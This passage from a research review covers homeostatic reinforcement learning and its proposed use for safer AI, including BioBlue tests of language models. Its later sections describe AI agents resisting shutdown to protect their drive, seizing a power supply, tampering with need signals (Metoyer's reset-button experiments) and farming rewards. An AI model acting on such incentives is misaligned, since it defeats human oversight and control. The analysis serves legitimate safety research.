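*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi, 2024) extended the approach to continuous movement and to images combined with other senses. In their nutrition study, Yoshida and colleagues credit this line of work with agents that learned to walk, navigate and forage according to their internal state. Also in 2024, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied the method to a robot. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida and colleagues cite the robot study as evidence that homeostatic motivation is robust enough for real-world systems. Because Yoshida helped design the robot, independent replications would make this assessment more convincing.

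The nutrition study tested whether agents trained this way also resemble animals over longer periods. Biologists study how animals balance nutrients by giving them a food with the wrong mixture, which forces them to eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another. Animals commonly compromise in one of three ways. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of two nutrients, red and blue, but its food is 80% red. The table shows how much it eats under each of the three rules and under a weighted version of the first.

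| Rule | Food eaten | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: minimize the sum of squared errors | 14.7 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Equal distance: make the surplus equal the shortage | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| No interaction: regulate blue and ignore red | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Closest distance, with blue weighted 16 times as heavily | 31.3 | 25 | 6.3 |

Agents with the ordinary body followed the closest-distance rule fairly well. Yoshida and colleagues obtained the equal-distance pattern from a body that converts a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other, and the no-interaction pattern from a body that discards any surplus or shortage of red. All three cases used the same reward function. When the researchers kept the ordinary body but weighted blue more heavily, the agents moved gradually from the closest-distance pattern towards the no-interaction pattern.

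This agreement was partly to be expected, because a drive made of squared deviations is already a closest-distance rule and the other two bodies were designed with their patterns in mind. The study adds the finding that agents still ended up near the predicted totals even though they had to learn to walk and find food.

In the test, the red and blue balls contained the same mixture of nutrients. Agents short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, even when the mixture was mostly red nutrient. They had learned which colour to approach and could not revise this when the contents changed, because their networks no longer learned during the test.

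Minimizing squared deviations also isn't the best way to stay alive on a poor diet. On the 80% red food, an agent that starts at its setpoint and follows the closest-distance rule would be 0.85 short of blue at the end of the 8,000-step test and would die at about step 9,400. It could last until about step 11,100 if it ate more, so that its surplus of red equalled its shortage of blue. An agent that weights blue 16 times as heavily would be 1.8 above its red setpoint by the end of the test, beyond the limit of 1. This is probably why, on some foods, too few of the weighted agents survived for Yoshida and colleagues to report an average.

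Laurencon and colleagues used a different algorithm in their 2021 continuous-time model. Their agent has one network that predicts how each action will change its body and surroundings, and another that estimates J, its discounted drive over the rest of its life. It usually picks the action with the lowest sum of expected drive and expected change in J. They avoided Q-learning because it works poorly with very short time steps, where a single action changes so little that all the actions have almost equal values.

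This agent lived in a flat, enclosed world with hidden resources at fixed places. Its muscles tired if it moved for too long, and it had to sleep. After training, J was lower near whichever resource the agent lacked, so the agent had learned where to go for each need. But the paper doesn't report how close the agent stayed to its setpoints or compare the agent with others.

The 2024 version reports the internal levels of an agent with two resources, whose setpoints were 1 and 2. Both levels first fell below zero, which a real store of food could not do, but the simulation allowed the agent to continue. The first level was near its setpoint by 6,000 iterations, the second was approaching its setpoint by 8,000, and behaviour levelled off by about 14,000.

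### Drive difference or a plain penalty

A designer could also penalise the drive at every step instead of rewarding its reduction. The same policy is optimal under both rewards if the agent lives indefinitely, as the link to reward shaping implies, but rewarding the reduction worked best in the 2021 comparison by Yoshida and colleagues, perhaps because it is easier to learn from. According to Laurencon and colleagues, that comparison also showed that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostasis. In the arena with coloured balls, an agent rewarded for every ball would have reason to keep eating past its setpoint, and a surplus of just over ten balls of one colour would kill it.

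Suppose again that the agent is 0.3 short of red and eats a ball. Under the difference rule, it immediately receives a reward of 5. Under a penalty of 100 times drive, its reward is −9 per step before the meal and −4 per step just afterwards. With γ = 0.99, this improvement would be worth 500 if it lasted forever, but the agent would have to learn this from hundreds of later steps, during which it also does many other things.

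Death also affects reward differently under each rule. An agent penalized at every step receives no more penalties once it dies, so it may learn to die quickly if it can. Under the difference rule, the drive at death counts in full, so the agent can't avoid a penalty by starving. A designer who uses the plain penalty therefore has to add a separate penalty for death.

The advantage of the difference rule may depend on the training method. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) penalizes agents for both homeostatic errors and movement. In its two-dimensional worlds, it trains neural networks with evolutionary algorithms, which typically score an agent's whole lifetime instead of assigning credit to individual actions. Those agents still learned to plan ahead when resources were sparse.

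When an agent also has a task to do, the reward for the task can outweigh a penalty for internal deviations. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) proposes multiplying the penalty by a weight λ and subtracting it from the task reward, and suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. A fixed weight doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 1, an action that adds 9 to the penalty is still worthwhile if it adds 10 to the task reward. The penalty would have to rise without limit near the edge of the safe range, or the designer would have to forbid such actions.

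### One learner for each need

The agents described so far combine all their needs into one drive and learn one set of values. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each need its own learner. Each learner receives a reward only for its own variable, and the learners compete when the agent chooses an action.

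One way to settle the competition is Q-decomposition, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars published in 2003 and which *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) cites. Each learner assigns a value to every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. If the food learner assigns 5 to going left and 1 to going right, and the water learner assigns them 2 and 7, the totals are 7 and 8, so the agent goes right.

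Adding up a separate reward for each need is equivalent to using a single drive only if the drive is a sum of one term per need. If D = (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)^(1/2), where x₁ and x₂ are the food and water deficits, the reward for food depends on thirst, so a learner that tracks only the food deficit cannot compute it. When the agent is split into one learner per need, the needs therefore no longer interact in the drive and compete only when the agent chooses an action.

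Dulberg and colleagues found that modular agents kept their internal variables in balance much better than a single learner did. The single learner's task becomes harder as the number of needs grows and when the world changes. In a room with 36 positions and four needs, each with 10 levels, it has to handle 360,000 combinations of position and need levels. Four learners that each see the position and one need have to handle 360 combinations each, or 1,440 in total. Neural networks generalize between similar situations, so these counts exaggerate the practical difference, but the difference still grows with every added need.

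A modular agent also explores without a bonus for novelty. When thirst is strongest, the water learner takes the agent to places that the food learner would never have chosen, and the food learner can learn from what the agent finds there. As the agent drinks, its thirst weakens and another learner takes over. A single learner is less likely to leave an adequate routine once it has found one, so many designs add random actions. In Laurencon and colleagues' 2024 simulations, about 30% of actions were exploratory over the agent's whole life.

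Separate learners can also produce a bad choice when their values are added together. Suppose an agent stands before two one-way doors, with food worth 5 behind one and water worth 5 behind the other. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and each learner calculates its values as if it will choose the next action, each values waiting at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Waiting then has a total value of 9 and each door has a total value of 5, so the agent waits forever. Basing each learner's values on the actions that the whole agent takes, including those the learner would not have chosen, solves this problem.

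Exploration is harder for a homeostatic agent than for an ordinary one, even with a single learner. Yoshida and colleagues point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has found water must keep returning to it while it looks for food. Candia-Rivera suggests letting the internal state control how random the agent's choices are, but hunger could make the agent either more cautious, relying on the food source it knows, or more random, searching for a new one. The better policy depends on whether the known source is enough to live on, much as it did for the foraging bird choosing between a steady and a variable place.

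### Sharing a partner's drive

A shared drive can also give an agent a reason to help another. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this with the formula

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

which resembles the drive described earlier for a parent and child.

The simplest world was inspired by capuchin monkeys that pass food through a mesh. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, the agent with the food can eat it, which makes its own energy high, or pass it, which makes its partner's energy high. When it passes the food, its own energy has a 10% chance of falling from high to low. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

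In this world, being low adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. If only the partner is low, passing the food reduces the shared drive by half of that, or about 1.5, and risks an average increase of 0.3, so the agent should help. If both are low, eating reduces the drive by about 2.9 and passing by only 1.5, so the agent should feed itself first.

Yoshida and Man compared agents that could observe their partner's energy, agents whose drive included their partner's drive, agents with both features and agents with neither. Only agents with a shared drive learned to help. When these agents couldn't observe their partner's energy, they passed food frequently and indiscriminately, which kept the partner's energy high most of the time. Those that could observe it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

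Letting an agent see that its partner was starving was not enough to make it help, because observation didn't change the reward and feeding the partner did nothing for the agent's own drive. The partner's death ended the episode for both, but under drive reduction, an agent near its setpoint has little further reward to gain and loses nothing when the episode ends. A fixed reward for every step would have given the agent a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, and observation could then have been useful.

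The result was the same in two larger worlds. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved freely, but an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Agents with a shared drive learned to fetch food for an immobilized partner. Here too, the episode ended if either agent died. If it had continued, the survivor would have had no partner to rescue it, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent might have learned to help out of self-interest.

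Real agents can't read each other's internal variables directly. In a further experiment, each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The agent with the food learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expressions. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions. Where there are two numbers, the first is for an agent that observed the raw expression and the second is for one that observed the decoded energy.

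| Agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes partner | 356 / 342 | 368 / 295 |
| Shares partner's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Does both | 2,625 / 2,812 | 1,125 / 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its setpoint and receives no food dies after about 333 steps, so the agents that only observed were hardly helping. Training the decoder clearly improved survival for agents that both observed their partner and shared its drive. For agents that only shared the drive, the results varied too much to tell whether training helped. Yoshida and Man did not expect untrained decoders to help as much as they did, and leave the explanation to future work.

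The decoder works because both agents express their energy in the same way. If a partner's expressions meant something different, the agent could misread hunger as satiety and withhold food. The designers also supplied the motive to help by adding the partner's drive with a weight of 0.5, and the agents learned how to act on it.

### What designers still choose by hand

The designer of a homeostatic agent still has to specify what matters. Yoshida and colleagues chose the setpoints, the rate at which nutrients fall, the effect of each food and the lethal limits, and they describe their nutrients as entirely hypothetical. They present some of this as an advantage, because a designer can use the body's dynamics and the weights on each need to predict and control an agent's long-term behaviour. But the agents that died on unbalanced food suggest that the weights are also easy to get wrong.

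The simulated worlds are also small, with the nutrition agents regulating two variables in one arena. Laurencon and colleagues warn that learning may not converge with a very large number of variables. Yoshida and colleagues add that nutrients are more interdependent in real metabolism than in their model, since a shortage of one can prevent the body from using another.

Animals also adapt much faster than these agents. Yoshida and colleagues cite insects that learn within hours which smell or colour signals a nutrient they lack, whereas their agents trained for the equivalent of 87 days and then stopped learning. They suggest training an agent in a general environment first, then letting it continue to learn in each new one. An undated preprint, *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, claims that agents can keep acquiring new behaviours from bodily information and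 motivation alone.

Another possibility is a network with memory that adapts without further training. Such networks usually need their latest reward as an input to tell which recent actions worked. Yoshida (2025) points out that a homeostatic agent already has this information, because its reward depends on how its internal state has just changed. If its red level has risen from −0.3 to −0.2, with blue at its setpoint, the network can infer a reward of 5. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that such a network might also learn an implicit model of its world and begin to explore actively. Yoshida's experiment used a much simpler problem than the arena. The agent repeatedly chose between options whose effects on its internal state changed over time.

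## Homeostatic goals as a proposal for safer AI

An agent in the coloured-ball arena has a reason to stop eating when it is full, because another ball would take it past its setpoint. Some researchers think far more capable AI systems would be safer with goals of this kind. Metoyer credits the proposal to Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, who argue that bounded, homeostatic objectives reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

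### The case for goals that can be met

The argument for homeostatic goals begins with the great harm an AI could do by pursuing a goal that has no upper limit. The usual example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI with the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paper clips as possible. However many it has made, one more would serve the goal better, so it always has a reason to take more metal, energy and land, even when people need them.

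An agent with a satiable goal gains nothing by exceeding its target. If the target is 100 paper clips and the drive is squared, the hundredth clip gives a reward of 1 and the next one gives −1. Pihlakas makes the case for such goals in an essay excerpted in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta). He points out that too much food or heat harms living things directly and also takes resources from their other needs. He concludes that bounded goals lower the stakes of each objective.

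Most systems have several goals, and an agent that adds them up may abandon one for another. Suppose two variables are each 4 units from their setpoints, and the agent has 4 units of effort to divide between them. If a unit is worth 1.1 on the first variable and 1 on the second, an agent that adds up these values does best by putting all its effort into the first. If the agent instead minimises the drive D = (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)^(1/2), where x₁ and x₂ are the distances from the setpoints, putting all its effort into one variable lowers drive from 22.6 to 16, while an even split lowers it to 5.7. An agent with goals like these should bring each variable close to its target and then stop. For goals with no natural ceiling, such as profit, Pihlakas and colleagues recommend diminishing returns, which also favour balance.

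However, the protection against sacrificing one goal depends on the shape of the drive. Suppose a task variable is 10 units from its setpoint and a safety variable is 1 unit away. An action that reduces the task deviation to 9.9 but increases the safety deviation to 3 lowers the drive above from 100.0 to 98.4, so the agent should take it. Under a plain sum of squares, the same action raises the drive from 101 to 107. The same shape that makes a very thirsty animal neglect mild hunger would make a machine neglect a small safety problem whenever its task was going badly.

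### Tests in gridworlds and with language models

Pihlakas and Pyykkö's benchmarks are gridworlds, simple simulated worlds where agents move between squares. The eight main environments cover homeostasis, diminishing returns, sustainable use of resources and sharing between agents. They are meant to expose agents that overfill a bounded need, pursue one objective at the expense of others, ignore safety constraints or use up a shared resource. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) say that ongoing gridworld comparisons may point to some weaknesses that language models share with standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

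*BioBlue* removes the grid and tests two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on the numbers alone. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on every task. In the main homeostasis task, a model had to keep two independent variables near a target of 100. At each step it read the current levels and its latest rewards, then replied with a whole number for how much of each variable to consume. Random changes also moved the levels up or down by a few units. The model couldn't consume a negative amount, so it had to wait when a level was too high. Deviations within a tolerance band carried no penalty.

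With only one variable to regulate, both models largely succeeded. With two, both models sometimes drove one variable far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both variables correctly for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second although it was already too high, and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at almost every step and finished 10,978 units above the target. In the published excerpts from these runs, the first variable stayed within about 10 units of its target, so the model could still regulate one variable while overshooting the target for the other.

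The published excerpt for Claude 3.5 Haiku on this task shows a milder fault. The model replied only with 0 or 7. These choices were too coarse to hold the levels steady, and one level drifted to 15 above its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no overall failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure rather than rank models. Their files of annotated examples, which contain only runs with failures, give a rough idea of how common failures were. One of GPT-4o mini's examples from the two-variable task is on the ninth sheet. If each file covers one model and one task, at least nine of the model's ten runs on that task contained some fault, though many may have been mild. Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, writes that models "occasionally" flip into runaway behaviour and seldom recover.

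The models also had trouble with diminishing returns. In this task, they divided up to 10 units per step between two resources, and each additional unit of a resource earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first resource from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the second. If a resource's value grows with the logarithm of its total, another unit of the second resource was then worth about seven times as much as another unit of the first. Performance improved when the prompt also said that balancing the two was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

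The experiments show that a model can understand a bounded goal, follow it for dozens of steps and then stop following it. These failures don't count against the boundedness argument, because the rewards in the homeostasis task turned negative as the variable kept rising, so an agent that competently maximized them would have stopped consuming. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since appeared, so the results may not hold for current systems.

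One possible explanation is that the models began to continue the pattern of their own earlier replies. After 15, 20, 25, for example, a model is likely to give 30 next, whatever the state of the variable. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours this explanation but calls it an open question why the failure occurs only with several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may combine different goals linearly, which would teach models to favour one goal instead of balancing them all.

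Pihlakas proposes testing the first explanation, that the model copies its own replies, by hiding its earlier replies from it. The model could still choose the best action, because it needs only the current levels to do so. If it still showed runaway behavior, copying could not be the cause.

### Why a bounded payoff doesn't bound effort

Even an agent that pursued its bounded goal perfectly might go to extremes, because it could always make success more certain. Suppose an agent has to keep a greenhouse at 20°C overnight. The heating has a 1% chance of failing, which would leave the greenhouse 10 degrees too cold and produce a drive of 100. The expected drive is 1. Each backup heater cuts the chance of failure to a tenth.

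| Backup heaters | Chance of failure | Expected drive | Gain from the last heater | Gain after a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.009 | −0.041 |

The gains can never add up to more than 1, just as total drive-reduction reward can't exceed the starting drive. But every heater brings some gain, so an agent that faces no penalty for adding heaters would keep adding them. It would also have a reason to guard against rarer causes of failure, such as a power cut or a person who might turn the heating off.

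Penalizing effort solves this version of the problem. With a penalty of 0.05 per heater, the agent stops at two. A satiable goal does improve safety here, because it allows a small penalty to stop the agent. The same penalty per paper clip would never stop an agent that gains 1 from every clip.

The designer still has to assign a penalty to every action that matters. In one of Metoyer's experiments, a small penalty for using a harmful shortcut restored normal learning, but Metoyer knew in advance which action to penalize. The greenhouse agent might find an action that nobody had penalized, such as persuading someone else to install the heaters.

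A shorter horizon also limits effort. The agent that buys two heaters is considering only one night. If it counted the next thousand nights equally, with the same risk each night, it would buy five, so effort grows slowly with the horizon. But an agent that cares only about tonight has no reason to repair a slow leak that will ruin the greenhouse next month.

If the goal is a tolerance band instead, so that any temperature from 18 to 22°C counts as ideal, the agent gains nothing by adjusting 19.9°C to 20°C. But it still gains by making the temperature less likely to leave the band. To remove that incentive too, the designer could have the agent accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold is called a satisficer.

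One backup heater would meet this threshold. So would a second AI built to make the chance of failure as small as possible, and a satisficer has no reason to reject that plan, so it could build a maximizer without being one itself. A setpoint rules out building a machine that produces as much heat as possible, because it would overshoot 20°C, but not one that maximizes the certainty of staying at 20°C. A penalty on effort would favour the heater, but only if the agent had to count the second AI's effort as its own.

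### What the targets leave out

The greenhouse agent might also take over the local power supply to protect its heating. Its drive depends only on temperature, so the takeover itself would not affect it. A designer who wants to prevent this has to add a variable for the power supply, and then another for each other thing the agent disturbs.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this problem gets worse as agents become more capable. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Under the conditions they set out, virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to meet it.

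This argument also applies to setpoints, because it already assumes that the objective has a best outcome. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains software for an electricity grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Zero outages is a satiable target, but if planned disconnections don't count as outages, the AI could reach it by disconnecting customers before the grid became overloaded. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective would have to convey a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want. Target values for a few variables convey very little of that information.

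Satiable goals also tend to have many equally good outcomes. The greenhouse can be at 20°C whether or not the agent has seized the power supply, so something other than the goal has to determine which plan the agent chooses. Marklund and colleagues' model breaks such ties with a fixed ordering unrelated to human wishes. A designer could instead break them in favour of the plan that does the least. This would be a more direct safeguard than the setpoint, but it requires a good measure of how much a plan does.

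Even a well-chosen objective may not become the goal that a trained system pursues. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) attributes this gap to three limitations: models can't represent every possible behaviour, training data cover only some situations, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The nutrition agents illustrate the second limitation. Their drive was bounded and correct, but they kept collecting blue balls after the balls' contents had changed.

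Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization can turn small gaps between the intended and actual goal into serious failures, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much. They therefore want to limit how strongly developers optimize general-purpose systems. Marklund and colleagues likewise find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results. Both proposals limit how well an agent can search for ways to achieve its goal, whatever form that goal takes. A designer could combine them with a satiable goal, which limits how much the agent can gain.

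### Regulating a task or regulating oneself

The greenhouse agent regulates something outside itself, but a homeostatic agent can also regulate its own condition, such as its battery charge or motor temperature. The two designs use the same mathematics but give the agent different reasons to stay switched on.

In their 2019 paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue for self-regulating machines. They ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues if its designers supplied all of them. They argue that a machine in an unpredictable world should have the overarching goal of preserving itself, as living things do. If a robot were made of soft materials that it could sense and that could be damaged, it would have something at stake in its actions. Man and Damasio think this could give it its own source of motivation, similar to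 feeling, and help it function in a wider range of environments.

Candia-Rivera develops a similar design without claiming that the machine would feel anything. The agent tracks variables such as energy, heat and mechanical strain, and receives a penalty when any of them leaves its preferred range. It must also be able to change its subgoals when its internal state deteriorates, instead of relying only on external reward. This would help a rescue robot that had to break off a search to recharge before its battery ran out.

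The same flexibility is dangerous if the threat to the robot's internal state is a person with an off switch. Suppose the robot treats being switched off as an empty battery, 10 units below its setpoint. With D = x², shutdown adds 100 to its drive, so the robot has a reason to prevent it by any means that adds less than 100. The designer could add people's needs to the robot's drive, as Yoshida and Man did with a partner's, but the robot would then weigh those needs against its own survival.

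If shutdown ends all reward, a robot at its setpoint has no reason to resist it, just as an animal killed at its setpoint loses no reward. The robot has a reason to resist if the designer counts being off as a deviation from the setpoint or adds a penalty for death. A machine meant to preserve itself needs one or the other.

An agent that regulates only task variables can still have a reason to resist shutdown. If switching off the greenhouse agent on a cold night would leave the greenhouse 5 degrees too cold, shutdown would add 25 to the drive it minimizes. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that strong optimization favours resistance to human control, because control rules out some ways to perform well. The greenhouse agent's reason disappears if another controller takes over the heating, but a robot that regulates its own battery charge would still have a reason to resist, because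 a replacement doing its work would not keep its battery charged.

The designer could also end all reward for the greenhouse agent when someone orders a shutdown, so that how cold the greenhouse gets afterwards doesn't affect the agent's reward. The agent's incentive to accept or resist the order would then depend on the temperature at the time. If the greenhouse was already 5 degrees too cold, the agent would have a reason to resist, because shutdown would deprive it of the reward of 25 for warming the greenhouse up. At exactly 20°C, it would have a slight incentive to be switched off, because it would avoid the small deviations of continued operation.

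## Agents that reset their own need signal

A homeostatic agent gets its reward from a measurement of its internal state, so it can also gain reward by changing the measurement. This is an example of what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward, for example by rewriting the program. It can also leave the rule unchanged and tamper with its input by supplying false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

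### The sensor, the stored need and the setpoint

A homeostatic agent's reward function includes the setpoint and the shape of the drive, and takes the measured internal state as input. Suppose a robot is 3 units short of battery charge and its drive is the square of the shortage. Charging fully gives a reward of 9. The robot could get the same reward through input tampering, either by making its battery sensor read "full" or by overwriting the reading stored in its memory.

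The robot could also tamper with the reward function by lowering its setpoint by 3 units. The reward for this is either 9 or 0, depending on how the rule treats a moving setpoint, but either way the robot loses its incentive to charge.

In each case the battery remains 3 units short. If a falsified sensor still responds to charging, the robot now has a reason to avoid its charger, because more charge would push the reading above the setpoint. The rule would not penalize the robot for running flat either, since it would calculate the final drive from the same false reading.

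Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to falsify a sensor that it also needs for its own decisions. This does little to stop a homeostatic agent from falsifying its need signal. The robot needs the battery reading mainly to judge when charging will produce reward. If the reading always matches the setpoint, charging never produces reward, so the robot has little further need for an accurate reading.

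Much of the concern about tampering involves agents whose reward has no tight limit. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares rats that press a lever for brain stimulation with an agent that has a "delusion box", an imaginary device for increasing its own observed reward. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a simulated world with a square where an agent can set all its later rewards to about 10¹⁶, so tampering is clearly the best policy there. A robot rewarded for drive reduction gains much less from tampering, because a false reading gives no more reward than a real charge and the robot's total reward can't exceed its starting drive.

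Farming is a separate problem, in which an agent repeatedly relieves the same need in the world to no purpose. For example, it might keep dropping a key and picking it up again because each pick-up reduces a need. Farming isn't tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the readings are accurate and the agent hasn't altered the rule.

### A button that zeroes every need

Metoyer tested whether a limit on total reward protects a standard learner from tampering. In the DoorKey task, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the KeyCorridor task, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earns a reward of almost 1 if it succeeds quickly and 0.1 if it succeeds at the time limit. It sees only a 7-by-7 area of its surroundings.

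The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, has a setpoint of 0 and grows at every step, by 1/160 in the main experiments. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door lowers the matching need to about zero. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent's reward is the task reward plus the fall in drive. This guides the agent through the task by rewarding steps such as picking up the key, which adds about 0.25 the first time.

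One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In the tampering experiments, this action set all three needs to zero, so using it at the start of an episode immediately earned the agent a reward of 0.75. This is input tampering because the action changes the stored needs but not the rule that calculates reward from them.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for 2 million steps per run. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded in each setting. Advantage normalization rescales the training signal.

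| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantage normalization | With reset | Without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 | 20 |

In total, agents with the reset learned DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need signal, with needs growing by 1/160 per step, raised this to 20 of 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1 of 20, which was worse than having no need signal.

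### The best policy still solves the task

The agents failed even though reaching the goal would have given them more reward than tampering alone. An agent that never reaches the goal can receive at most 0.75 in total, however often it resets its needs. An agent that resets them once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, the median length of the shortest route in DoorKey, receives 0.75 at once and a task reward worth about 0.82 after discounting. Its needs grow to at most 0.11 each on the way, which lowers the reward by no more than about 0.03, so its total is above 1.5.

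Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that every layout had a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75. In DoorKey, the best routes with a reset earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.69 to 0.72 on the same layouts.

Metoyer also calculated the exact best policy for a smaller, simplified version of DoorKey. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, this policy used the reset once at the start and then went to the goal. But the reset added only 0.012 to the total reward, so the incentive to use it was weak even for a perfect optimizer.

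### What the agents did instead

The agents' choices stayed close to random, whereas the rats with electrodes pressed their button compulsively. Metoyer measured this with entropy, which is zero when an agent always chooses the same action and 1.946 when it chooses all seven actions equally often. The median entropy in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 without it.

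An agent choosing at random would use the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents used it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew quickly. They typically picked up the key but rarely opened the door, and their episodes lasted almost until the time limit.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. A random agent uses the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode, which keeps its needs low and should earn it most of the 0.75. An agent then has little to learn from the need signal except when to use the reset.

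The reset also removes most of the guidance that the needs provided. If the agent last used the reset seven steps ago, the reward for picking up the key is only about 0.002 instead of 0.25. This loss of guidance could explain why agents with the reset failed when normalization was off, because the task reward alone also failed in all 20 DoorKey runs without normalization. It can't fully explain the failures with normalization on, because the task reward alone was then enough in 11 of 20 runs.

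The normalization itself may explain the rest. The advantage of an action, A, is how much better it turned out than the value network predicted. Normalization subtracts the average advantage in a batch, μ, and divides by the standard deviation, σ:

Ã = (A − μ)/σ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes advantage normalization as a common trick that changes the exact direction of learning but often improves the result. Suppose one step in a batch of 512 reaches the goal and has an advantage of 0.9, while every other step has an advantage of 0. Normalization raises the 0.9 to about 22.6, so the agent learns much more from this rare success. *TRiMS* (2026) describes similar amplification in language models, where it can make training unstable.

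In a batch without a success, normalization amplifies whatever differences in advantage remain. If one step in seven is a reset with a positive advantage and all other advantages are zero, each reset has a normalized advantage of about 2.4, however small the original. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) similarly criticizes normalization for keeping updates large as a policy approaches the optimum, when advantages should shrink and learning should slow down. An agent that already earns most of the available need reward could therefore keep adjusting when it presses instead of learning to reach the goal.

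In the training records, 79 of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at least once. Of the 77 that later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success rate fell, so most never learned it, rather than learning it and then being distracted by the reset. The records don't show whether normalization was responsible. Turning normalization off didn't help the agents with the reset, but it also stopped agents from learning from the task reward alone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalization.

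PPO also included a small bonus for random choices, which could have kept the agents' choices random once they had little left to learn from the need signal. Metoyer did not vary this bonus. Metoyer identifies *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) as the closest parallel. Agents in that study settled on locally rewarding strategies before they found safer ones. A small randomness bonus had no effect, and a large one made training unstable.

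### Charging for the reset

A small charge for each use of the reset was enough to restore learning in DoorKey.

| Cost per use | Successful runs out of 20 | Median share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

If each reset carries a penalty of 0.1, a random agent that resets 91 times per episode loses 9.1, about twelve times the most it can gain from meeting its needs. This gives it a strong incentive to stop resetting, and once it stops, picking up the key and opening the door are well rewarded again. With a penalty of 0.01, it loses only 0.91, so the incentive is much weaker.

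With a reset penalty of 0.1, the agents still learned more slowly than they did without the reset. Their success rate averaged 60% over all of training, compared with 90% without the reset. Metoyer had expected this penalty to be too low, and had predicted that only 3 of the 20 runs would succeed.

### Farming at a loss

All nine DoorKey agents that failed without the reset were farming. With normalization on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster, from 0 of 20 runs at 1/160 per step to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

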